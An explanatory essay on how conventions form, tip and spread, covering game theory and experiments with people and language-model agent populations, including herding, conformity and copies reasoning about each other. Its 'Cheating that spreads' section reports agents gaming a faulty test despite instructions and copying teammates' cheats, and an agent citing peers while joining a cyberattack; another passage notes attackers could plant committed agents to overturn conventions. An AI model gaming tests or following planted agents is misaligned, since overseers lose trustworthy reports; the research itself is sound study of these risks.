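The new rule is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.6, which requires *r* to be above 0.5. If *r* is below 0.5, the person chooses the old rule. Anyone who revises later has even more reason to choose the old rule, because fewer people still follow the new one by then, so the belief is self-fulfilling.

In the opposite case, everyone follows the old rule and expects a move to the new one. The share on the new rule will be 1 − *e*^(−*t*), and its weighted average is 1/(2 + *r*). This is never more than one half, so switching is never worthwhile, however patient people are.

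A very patient person cares about the whole period until they can next revise their choice. On average, the others wait just as long to revise theirs, so they will have switched for about half of that period. The person therefore faces nearly the same decision as someone who expects half the others to follow each rule, and the risk-dominant old rule is the better choice.

Expectations matter from mixed starting points too. The table shows what can happen for different shares of people who start on the new rule.

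| Discount rate *r* | Old rule certain to win | Either rule can win | New rule certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 24% | 24% to 100% | – |
| 0.5 | below 33% | 33% to 100% | – |
| 1 | below 40% | 40% to 90% | above 90% |
| 10 | below 56% | 56% to 65% | above 65% |

At a very high discount rate, the range of starting shares from which either rule can win shrinks towards 60%, the critical mass when people respond only to the current share. At a low discount rate, the new rule can win from a starting share of only 24%, provided that everyone expects it to win.

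A convention can last even when people hold different beliefs. Oyama and colleagues studied games in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. They showed that if a population can reach one equilibrium from any starting point, and always returns to it from nearby, that equilibrium is the only one that forward-looking people can never leave. This holds even when people's forecasts differ and some are wrong, as long as the forecasts are consistent with everyone being rational. But in games with more than two players, they found cases in which a population could move from either of two conventions to the other.

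### Could AI agents abandon a good convention?

In the example, whether people meet the condition for abandoning the new rule depends on how heavily they discount the future between revisions. At a discount rate of 5% a year, anyone who revises a choice more than once every ten years meets it, and most people revise most of their choices more often than that. Their good conventions still last because the belief that everyone will keep to the new rule is also self-fulfilling. A person who believes this does best by keeping to the rule too.

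Applying this to AI agents is an inference from the theory. If agents revised their choices about once an hour, 95% of them could abandon a convention within three hours. Agents built on the same model might also draw the same forecast from the same news, making it easier for them all to expect a collapse at once. But an agent whose task ends with the current deal has no reason to look ahead, so it would respond only to the share of agents currently following the convention. The risk is therefore greater for long-running agents with lasting goals, such as managing a company's contracts.

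The only reason agents can't return to the new rule is that they revise their choices at different times. If a standards body set a date on which everyone could switch at once, each agent that expected the others to switch would choose the new rule, because it would get a payoff of 4 instead of 2. Krugman makes a similar point about workers who can move at no cost. They all go where they expect the others to go, so either outcome is possible from any starting point.

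### Committed minorities among people

Sometimes a few people follow a new convention at a loss until others join them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many such people it takes to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each suggested a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each person saw only their own choice and their partner's, and nobody knew how large the group was.

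Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. The largest share of confederates in these groups was 21%. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members adopted the new name. Two groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

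The reward is the same for either name, so a person should switch only when more than half of their partners use the new one. A committed group of 25% can be enough because people judge from a limited number of encounters. Suppose everyone else remembers 12 partners, uses the name that came up more often, and tosses a coin to break ties. If 20% of the population is committed, a few others will meet an unusual run of committed partners and switch, but the total using the new name settles at about 21%. If 25% is committed, enough people switch at first to make others switch too, and this continues until most people have switched.

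Centola and colleagues used a similar model. Memories of 9 to 13 encounters fitted their participants' behaviour well, and with a memory of 12, the model's threshold was 24.3% in large populations. Longer memories raise the threshold, but it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 encounters. A bias towards the established name raised it only slightly. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% in simulations of language to nearly 40% in studies of gender conventions. In the two-rule example, a person would need to meet the new rule in more than 60% of remembered encounters, so installing the new rule would take a larger committed group than undoing it.

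The participants could not anticipate a change, because they did not know that anyone was committed or how many people used each name. In a population that can see the current share and look ahead, a committed group might succeed partly by making others expect it to win. In the two-rule example with a discount rate of 0.1, a committed group of 24% could be enough, but only if the others believed that everyone who revised would join.

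### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated this kind of experiment with language models. They used the naming game with the same payoffs and five-encounter memory as in the previous section. In the main version, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. The researchers shuffled the letters for every choice so that their order could not guide the agents.

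All four models tested developed shared conventions. Populations of agents agreed on a letter within 15 rounds with three of the models, and took longer with Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents reached agreement at about the same speed as smaller ones. Populations that could choose from the whole alphabet also agreed, always on "A", which single agents already preferred.

The researchers then limited the choice to Q and M. Single agents showed no significant preference between these letters, but populations of all four models settled on M more often. In Llama 3.1, the difference first appeared in an agent's third encounter. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and nearly always switched to their partner's after a failure. But after two failures in a row, agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then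 M chose Q only 45% of the time. This difference made M more common, and later encounters reinforced its lead.

A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant also developed a collective preference in a test with random strings, so assistant training can't be the only cause of such preferences.

The researchers tested how easily a convention could be overturned. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention.

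| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention is close to the human level for Claude, but ranges from zero to two-thirds of the population for the other models. Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q as their convention switched to M without any committed agents, even though the payoffs for both are the same. Ashery and colleagues explain this by basins of attraction, meaning that more combinations of agents' memories lead to M, and agents that stray from it tend to return.

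The differences between models are harder to interpret. Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters in this test instead of five, and a shorter memory makes a convention easier to overturn. Llama 3 also had only three runs for each figure, while the others had ten. Llama 2 often miscounted its own past choices in comprehension checks, so its high thresholds may partly reflect poor use of its memory. The results also depend on which letters the agents choose between. When Llama 3 populations chose between F and J, they split 24 to 16, a much weaker preference than the one for M over Q.

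The agents also coordinated imperfectly. Ashery and colleagues found that they often treated the partner as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact thresholds may not hold for current ones. But the experiment shows that a threshold measured in people can be far too high or too low for a population of language models. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit this by planting instructions in some of the agents. Controlling one agent would be enough in populations where a single committed agent can overturn the convention.

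### Memory, movement and networks

Agents in the experiments above could meet anyone in their population. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), simple simulated agents interact only with their neighbours on a network. Each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two conventions was more common among its neighbours over the current step and the last few steps it remembers. Committed agents never change their convention, but they can move by swapping places with a neighbour. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each of 432 combinations of settings.

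Committed agents that stayed in place had to make up about 25% of the population to overturn the convention, but if they moved even occasionally, they needed only about a tenth of that share. A committed agent that stays in place affects only its own neighbours, who often have more ordinary agents around them than committed ones. When committed agents move, they sometimes end up next to one another and convert a neighbour, who then helps convert others. Given enough time, the new convention took over in most of the settings tested.

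Shymanski and colleagues therefore also measured how long a complete change takes. In the equation they fitted to more than 350,000 simulations, doubling the share of committed agents cuts the time by almost two-thirds. Memory delays a change more than it prevents one. The change takes about 60% longer when agents remember ten earlier steps than when they remember none, and remembering 20 instead of ten adds only about another 18%.

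The very low thresholds depend on how the model is set up. Only the committed agents move, and nobody is committed to the old convention. Ordinary agents copy their neighbours and have no payoffs or forecasts. If supporters of the old convention could move too, they might win back some of the converts. Shymanski and colleagues present the model as a way to study mechanisms, not to predict what any particular population will do.

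The type of network and the size of the population had little effect on the threshold in these simulations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that network structure does matter for language models. It defines the critical share as the size of the smallest committed group that overturns a convention in at least half of the runs, with 200 runs for each group size. It compares committed agents placed in the best-connected, least-connected and random positions.

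## Do AI agents go along with the group against their own judgement?

In most of the experiments so far, agents chose between options that were about equally good, so they gave up little by following others. An agent gives up more by following the group when it has evidence or an opinion that favours a different choice. Economists have given two main reasons why people conform anyway. People may treat others' choices as evidence, or they may want to avoid the consequences of standing out. Both motives can lead to the same behaviour, but different things end it.

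### Learning from others' choices

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can ignore their own information. Suppose agents decide one after another whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal that is right two times in three, sees what earlier agents chose, and wants only to choose correctly.

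If the first agent buys, the others can tell that its signal was good, so the odds that the product is good are 2 to 1. If the second agent also gets a good signal and buys, the odds rise to 4 to 1. A bad signal would then only halve the third agent's odds to 2 to 1, so it buys whatever its signal. The others therefore learn nothing from its choice, and the fourth agent faces the same odds of 4 to 1. This is an information cascade, in which later agents ignore their own evidence and copy earlier agents.

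*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for an agent to follow its own signal. Let *b* be the public belief, which is the probability that the product is good given all earlier choices, and let *q* be the accuracy of an agent's signal. The agent follows its signal only if *b* is between 1 − *q* and *q*. After two purchases, *b* is 0.8, which is above the *q* of about 0.67, so the agent ignores its signal.

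The public belief stops moving once a cascade begins, as *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) shows for a similar model. An agent that understands this learns no more from ten purchases in a row than from two. An agent that treats each purchase as a separate piece of evidence becomes far too confident:

| Purchases in a row | Chance that the product is good | Chance according to an agent that counts every purchase |
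|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.9% |

If agents follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, one cascade in five ends in the wrong choice. If 101 agents instead chose before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

A cascade among agents that understand it is also easy to break. Suppose a hundred agents have bought the product, and the next to choose is an expert whose signal is known to be right nine times in ten. A bad signal moves the expert's odds from 4 to 1 in favour of the product to 9 to 4 against it, so the expert refuses. The next agent sees this and refuses too, even if its own signal is good. Agents that had counted just ten purchases as ten separate pieces of evidence would still put the odds at about 114 to 1 in favour after the expert refused, and would go on buying.

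Arghal and colleagues also tested how language models update their beliefs in a scenario about buying a car. The models reacted too little to information that agreed with their prior belief and too much to information that contradicted it. As a result, they ignored their own signals only when the public belief was stronger than the theory predicts would be necessary. This suggests that models resist cascades when they have a clear private signal and know how accurate it is.

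### Avoiding the cost of standing out

People may also conform because others judge them by what they do. In Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model, people have different tastes but also care what others infer about them. If esteem matters enough, many people with different tastes choose exactly the same action, because even a small departure would make them look like extremists. Only people with extreme tastes act differently.

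Timur Kuran applied a similar idea to politics and called it preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view one does not hold. Suppose 20 people discuss a rule that 16 of them privately oppose. An opponent who speaks honestly gains 1 but loses twice the share of the other 19 who support the rule aloud. An opponent who goes along with the rule gets 0.

If everyone else supports the rule aloud, an opponent who speaks up gains 1 and loses 2. If the other 15 opponents all speak up, only four people support the rule, so the loss falls to about 0.42 and speaking up is worthwhile. Silence and open opposition are therefore both equilibria. An opponent will speak up only if they expect at least ten others to do so, so the critical mass is ten.

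In this example, each of the 16 opponents does best to stay silent if they expect the rest to stay silent, even if they all know that they are the majority. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject the norm but mistakenly believe that the others accept it. Kuran argued that a regime that depends on such mistakes can seem secure and then collapse suddenly when people discover how many others oppose it.

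### Herding over songs

The largest test of herding among language models copies a 2006 experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several separate "worlds" with the same songs to see whether the same ones became popular in each.

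Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this with 168,480 agents built on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could have appeared in the models' training data, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs independently. Eight worlds of 720 agents had weak social influence, meaning that agents saw how many recommendations each song had. In eight more worlds, influence was strong because the list also put the most recommended songs first. All the agents in a world used the same model but had different ages, nationalities and musical tastes.

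The researchers measured how far each world departed from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in a world with social influence and *q*ᵢ is its share in the independent world. On average, this divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate how much the shares moved. For example, if two songs were equally popular in the independent world, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19, nearly ten times as much, although the shares moved only three times as far.

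Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less than other models. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged close to as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less.

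Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did, for all 13 models. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only under strong influence. Herding among people also tended to correct itself, and in 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity correlated more strongly with independent judgement in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, this correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

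Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is only rough. People listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and always tried four. The agents also had little information when they chose from 48 titles, so it was reasonable to use the counts. When the researchers let them try 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear.

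The agents had no reason to avoid standing out, because nobody rewarded them for agreeing. They also got no reward for being right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they treated the counts as evidence or just followed a prominent number.

### Herding in conversation

Many earlier studies of herding told a model what other agents had supposedly chosen. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, first posted in September 2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, argues that such designs can create the effect they are meant to measure. Six recent models identified the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65% of cases, and judged that about half of the prompts steered agents towards a result. In about 84% of the studies of conformity and peer influence, at least half of the models identified the purpose.

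The researchers then repeated a herding experiment in which each agent had seen a count of its peers' answers. In their version, agents had to work out the others' answers from a round-table discussion, and they changed their own answers less often. The odds of changing were 1.54 times as high when agents saw a count. For example, if 40% of agents changed their answers after a discussion, about 51% would do so after seeing a count.

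*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the original herding was probably an artefact. The result supports a weaker claim, because a discussion also makes it harder to tell what the majority thinks, and agents may have followed the majority less for that reason. Real agents will also often see counts, such as ratings and download figures. Hashemi and colleagues avoided one of the audit's main criticisms by using counts that came from the agents' own choices, but some models may still have recognised the famous experiment.

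Conversation can also help groups correct mistakes. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities of agents, most with 32 members. The agents answered either mathematics problems with two possible answers or questions about political statements, and exchanged short arguments for eight rounds. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and treated some others as friendly and some as unfriendly.

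Most communities began with weak opinions and moved towards either consensus or two firm camps. They did not simply adopt the initial majority view. With two of the four models in the main experiments, that majority weakened or lost in 11% to 12% of communities. On mathematics problems, groups switched from a wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. On political statements, which had no correct answer, opinion shifted to the right more often than to the left.

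The researchers fitted these changes with an equation much like the majority-force model, but with a separate private leaning for each agent. In its simplest form, the chance that agent *i* says yes is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*h*)), with *h* = *β* Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ + *g*ᵢ

where *s*ⱼ is 1 if agent *j* says yes and −1 if it says no, *J*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a friendly connection and −1 for an unfriendly one, *β* is the strength of social influence, and *g*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning. An agent with a leaning of 1 says yes 73% of the time when alone. If *β* is 0.5 and three friends all say no, it says yes only 38% of the time.

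The model fit much better when friendly and unfriendly connections had different strengths. Agents moved towards friends more strongly than they moved away from opponents, which favours consensus. Agents with the correct answer to a mathematics problem also had more influence than agents with a wrong one, possibly because their arguments were better. But agents also reconsidered the problem in every round and could have found some mistakes themselves.

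### Evidence divided among agents

A group can fail even when its members together know enough to choose correctly. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four agents choose between options A and B. All of them know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of B. If the facts are equally important, B is better by four to three, but each agent starts with three facts for A and one for B. If every agent reports everything it knows, the group hears 12 statements for A and only four for B.

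Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind with groups of four Claude agents, in scenarios such as hiring and investment. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed the facts.

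*Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) found a similar gap across 15 models, with 30.1% accuracy in groups and 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. It attributed the failures partly to agents not considering what others might know but had not said. An agent that considered this would ask the others for facts nobody had mentioned.

Agents also need to recognise when several messages repeat the same evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models discount exact repetitions. But three agents that rely on the same model, documents or tool may provide much less information than three independent agents would. In *GraphEcho* (2026), Qwen3-4B responded more to extra routes from the same source than to extra sources. GPT-5-mini usually did better, becoming more confident with extra sources and less confident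 with extra routes. But when the evidence conflicted, extra routes supporting a claim also made it more confident, although they did not change its verdict. Research reviewed in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) shows that models can recognise where evidence came from and still fail to take this into account.

AI agents may make the same mistakes even when they judge separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. Agreement between accurate models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

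Making agents more sceptical of everyone would not solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and many models trusted that source too much. More distrust would help there, but in a hidden-profile task it could lead agents to dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic found that every model it tested could recognise in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but they did not reliably act on this unless prompted.

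### Public agreement and private opposition

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether agents hide their views. In each of 100 scenarios, such as a meeting about returning to the office, 16 of the 20 agents had instructions to oppose a policy privately and four to support it. The agents first gave their private views, then discussed the policy in public. After two rounds, one participant announced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them.

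YS counted an opponent as conforming if its public statements were supportive or neutral. YS also counted how often open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the announcement. It calls such a rise a cascade, although this was a wave of dissent.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | Same, without prompts to conform | Scenarios with a wave of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
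| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The original prompt told opponents that others seemed to support the policy and that their goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in". The third column gives the results after YS removed both statements. Conformity remained above 50% for every model, and YS concludes that it emerges from the interaction between agents.

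That conclusion is too strong, because the shorter prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, and YS had designed these descriptions to put social pressure on dissenters. In one, opposing a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers could look "anti-environment". YS also assigned the agents' opinions, so the experiment measures how a model plays someone who disagrees with a policy in an awkward meeting, which may differ from how it treats its own conclusions.

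The scoring may also have counted honest statements as conformity. YS searched statements for words such as "concerns" or "reasonable" and counted anything neutral as conformity. In the leaf-blower scenario, opponents found the goal understandable but the timetable too fast, so they could have honestly given a balanced statement. Human readers agreed with the scorer 82% of the time and found more conformity than it did, but they checked only GPT-4o-mini's statements.

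It is also unclear how much of the silence was pluralistic ignorance. After the discussion, YS asked agents from three models what share of the group privately opposed the policy, which was in fact 80%. GPT-4o agents guessed 49% on average, and most thought opponents were a minority, as pluralistic ignorance requires. GPT-4o-mini agents guessed 66% on average, and only 15% thought opponents were a minority. Most of these agents apparently knew that the majority agreed with them, yet many still conformed. For Kimi-K2.7, YS reports an average guess of 42% but also that only 0.1% of agents guessed below half, and these figures can't both be right.

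YS also tried stronger announcements. When the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who shared its concerns, waves of dissent became more common with GPT-4o (64% of scenarios) and Llama (47%). They were less common, at 25% and 36%, when it claimed that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition. Agents may have doubted the poll, but the result also fits the idea that hearing who might speak up is more useful than hearing what people think.

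### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to report the problem if they could not finish. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

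When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was less common but did not stop when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, as 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated.

Vaid considers that the "accepted" label may work as permission, or that the record may simply show agents how to pass the test. There is evidence for both. When agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a single sentence explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which showed them a method but did not give them permission.

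In one comparison, the group accounted for a fairly small part of this copying. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still cheated when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt. The copying was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

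Unlike the dissenters in YS's experiment, honest agents often changed what others did. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. The warnings gave the others useful information by naming the faulty test and the rule, and agents lost no standing in the group by following them. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

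Outside these experiments, an OpenAI agent taking part in a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. However, an agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

### When does anticipating conformity weaken a norm?

Agents that only want to be right should give agreement less weight if they expect others to conform. An agent that realises the last 98 of 100 buyers copied the first two will change its mind as soon as it sees better evidence. But if agents treat copies as independent judgements, each new copy makes the group harder to correct. Developers can reduce this risk by having some agents answer before they see what the others chose.

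The same reasoning can show that a norm lacks real support. In the example of the 20 people, opponents of the rule support it aloud when they expect others to do so. An agent that understands this will infer little about private opinion from a unanimous meeting. But it may still have a good reason to stay silent, because the harm it risks by speaking up depends on what others do, not on what they think.

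In the two-rule example, suppose a trustworthy poll finds that 80% of people want to move to the new rule. Switching is worthwhile only for someone who expects more than 60% of the others to switch, which means expecting more than three-quarters of those in favour to switch. Someone who expects only half of those in favour to switch will forecast 40% and keep the old rule. If everyone expects this, the old rule survives even though everyone knows that most people want to replace it.

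Agents that anticipate one another entrench a norm when they expect others to keep following it despite their doubts, and weaken it when they expect others to act on those doubts. A binding secret ballot removes the need to guess what others will do. Opponents of the norm can vote against it without standing out, and if they win, everyone switches together.

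## What changes when the agents are copies of one another?

A secret ballot lets people abandon a norm together, but copies of one program may do so without a ballot, because the same input can lead them all to the same choice. An agent that knows its partner is a copy can take this into account and may cooperate where standard game theory predicts it will defect. But copies are at a disadvantage when they need to do different things.

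### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

Suppose an AI agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. As the first section explained, causal decision theory recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it treats the agent's choice as evidence of the copy's.

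The best argument for defecting is that the agent can't affect what the copy does. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns the agent 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defects, defecting earns it 1 instead of 0. A friend who could see the copy's choice and wanted the agent to earn as much as possible would advise defecting either way. The agent knows this, so it seems odd for it to cooperate just because it can't see the choice itself.

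A causal theorist would say that agents who cooperated with their copies were merely lucky in their partners, and that each could have earned 5 by defecting. Evidential theorists answer that exact copies can't choose differently, so the only possible payoffs are 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Agents that reason causally can foresee that they will earn less against their copies than evidential agents earn against theirs.

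A common objection to evidential theory involves an imaginary gene that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer, but giving it up wouldn't prevent the disease. Defenders reply that people who notice their craving already have that evidence, so choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence. An agent facing its copy has no such early sign, because the two share the reasoning that produces the choice, and the agent doesn't know what it will choose until that reasoning is finished.

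Few real partners are exact copies. If an agent expects its partner to match its choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it makes, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is therefore worth more if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. In the two-rule example, the new rule is worth 4*q* and the old one 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so the new rule is better if *q* is above 2/3. The 60% threshold from the first section applies to agents that treat the others' choices as independent of their own.

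The dispute matters less to a developer who writes the program for both agents. The developer's decision causes both agents' choices, so either theory recommends a program that cooperates with its copies. The dispute matters more when separate users deploy the same model, because neither user controls the other's agent.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how an agent could come to treat its own choice as evidence. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other agents in it, but not about itself. In the paper, an "embedded agent" has beliefs about whole "universes", each describing how the agent and everything around it behave. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe.

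Suppose such an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner is a copy, and that a partner who isn't a copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The agent's action doesn't cause its partner's action but is evidence about it, so the agent puts the chance that its partner will cooperate if it does at 75%. This is above 5/7, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate whenever it thought the chance of facing a copy was above 3/7.

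The researchers measure similarity by this shared information. Let *w*(*π*, *ν*) be the probability that the agent gives to having policy *π* in environment *ν*. The degree of similarity is

*S* = log [*w*(*π*, *ν*) / (*w*(*π*)*w*(*ν*))]

The average of *S* is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. In the example, the average is about 0.19 bits if the agent is also equally likely to choose either action. It would be 1 bit if the agent were certain it faced a copy, and 0 if it were certain it did not. Meulemans and colleagues proved that when *S* is always 0, an embedded agent behaves like a standard one.

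Copies also have to recognise each other. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each agent cooperates once it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy. If they start out less confident than that, both defect. Each round in which their moves match makes them more confident, because an unrelated partner might have moved differently.

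But some unrelated partners would also defect in every round, and no number of matching defections can distinguish them from a copy. Let *α* be the probability that each agent initially gives to facing a copy, and *m* the share of unrelated partners that it expects to defect forever against a defector. The agents end up cooperating only if

*α* > *m*/(1 + *m*)

If *m* is 20%, the threshold for *α* is one in six, or about 17%. Two copies that start with *α* at 20% eventually cooperate, while two that start at 10% defect forever, even though they are also identical to each other.

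Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high *α* is reasonable because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents. This argument applies to an ideal agent that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A language model gets its expectations from training, so it could start far above or below the threshold.

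### Embedded equilibria

The researchers call it a subjective embedded equilibrium when each agent makes the best choice given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how others' choices are related to its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one account of how their choices are related and use it to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently.

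Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a driver who considers running a red light assumes that the other drivers will still obey their lights. In an embedded equilibrium, the driver would allow for similar drivers running their red lights too.

These definitions build on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria. If twins always cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so it is unclear what an agent should infer from defecting. Spohn solves this by first giving every action a nonzero probability. Suppose that both twins cooperate with probability 1 − *ε*, both defect with probability *ε*, and they never differ. An agent that cooperates should then expect 3 and one that defects should expect 1, however small *ε* is. Mutual cooperation is the limit as *ε*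 goes to zero. Spohn takes the pattern of dependence as given, whereas the agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn it.

Their main theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to embedded agents in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees every action. Each agent's beliefs must contain a grain of truth, which now means giving some weight to its own real behaviour as well as the others', and must not rule out any action. Under these conditions, after enough time, the agents are very likely to be within any chosen margin of error of a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all started with the same beliefs, their behaviour also comes close to an embedded equilibrium, not just a subjective one.

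The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the agents believe their choices are unrelated, so mutual defection remains possible. The belief that supports cooperation is each agent's belief that its partner would defect if it defected itself. That belief may go untested, because neither agent defects once both have settled on cooperating.

This problem is worse when agents see only part of what happens and don't know their payoffs in advance. In that case, Meulemans and colleagues proved that any fixed behaviour can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that expects disaster if it changes course will never do so, and will therefore never discover that it was wrong.

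### How copies can foresee each other without contradiction

The grain of truth is hard to obtain here because each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other's. For A to predict B, A's list of hypotheses must include B's strategy. But B's strategy depends on B's own list, which must include A's strategy. If A adds B's current strategy to its list, A's best reply may change, so B's list may then need a new entry, and so on. Listing every possible program doesn't help, because an ideal agent that weighs all programs is too complex to be a program itself, so it isn't on the list.

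A reflective oracle breaks this loop. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than one half?", even when the program consults the oracle itself. Suppose a program asks this question about itself, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, so it answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold either answer counts as correct.

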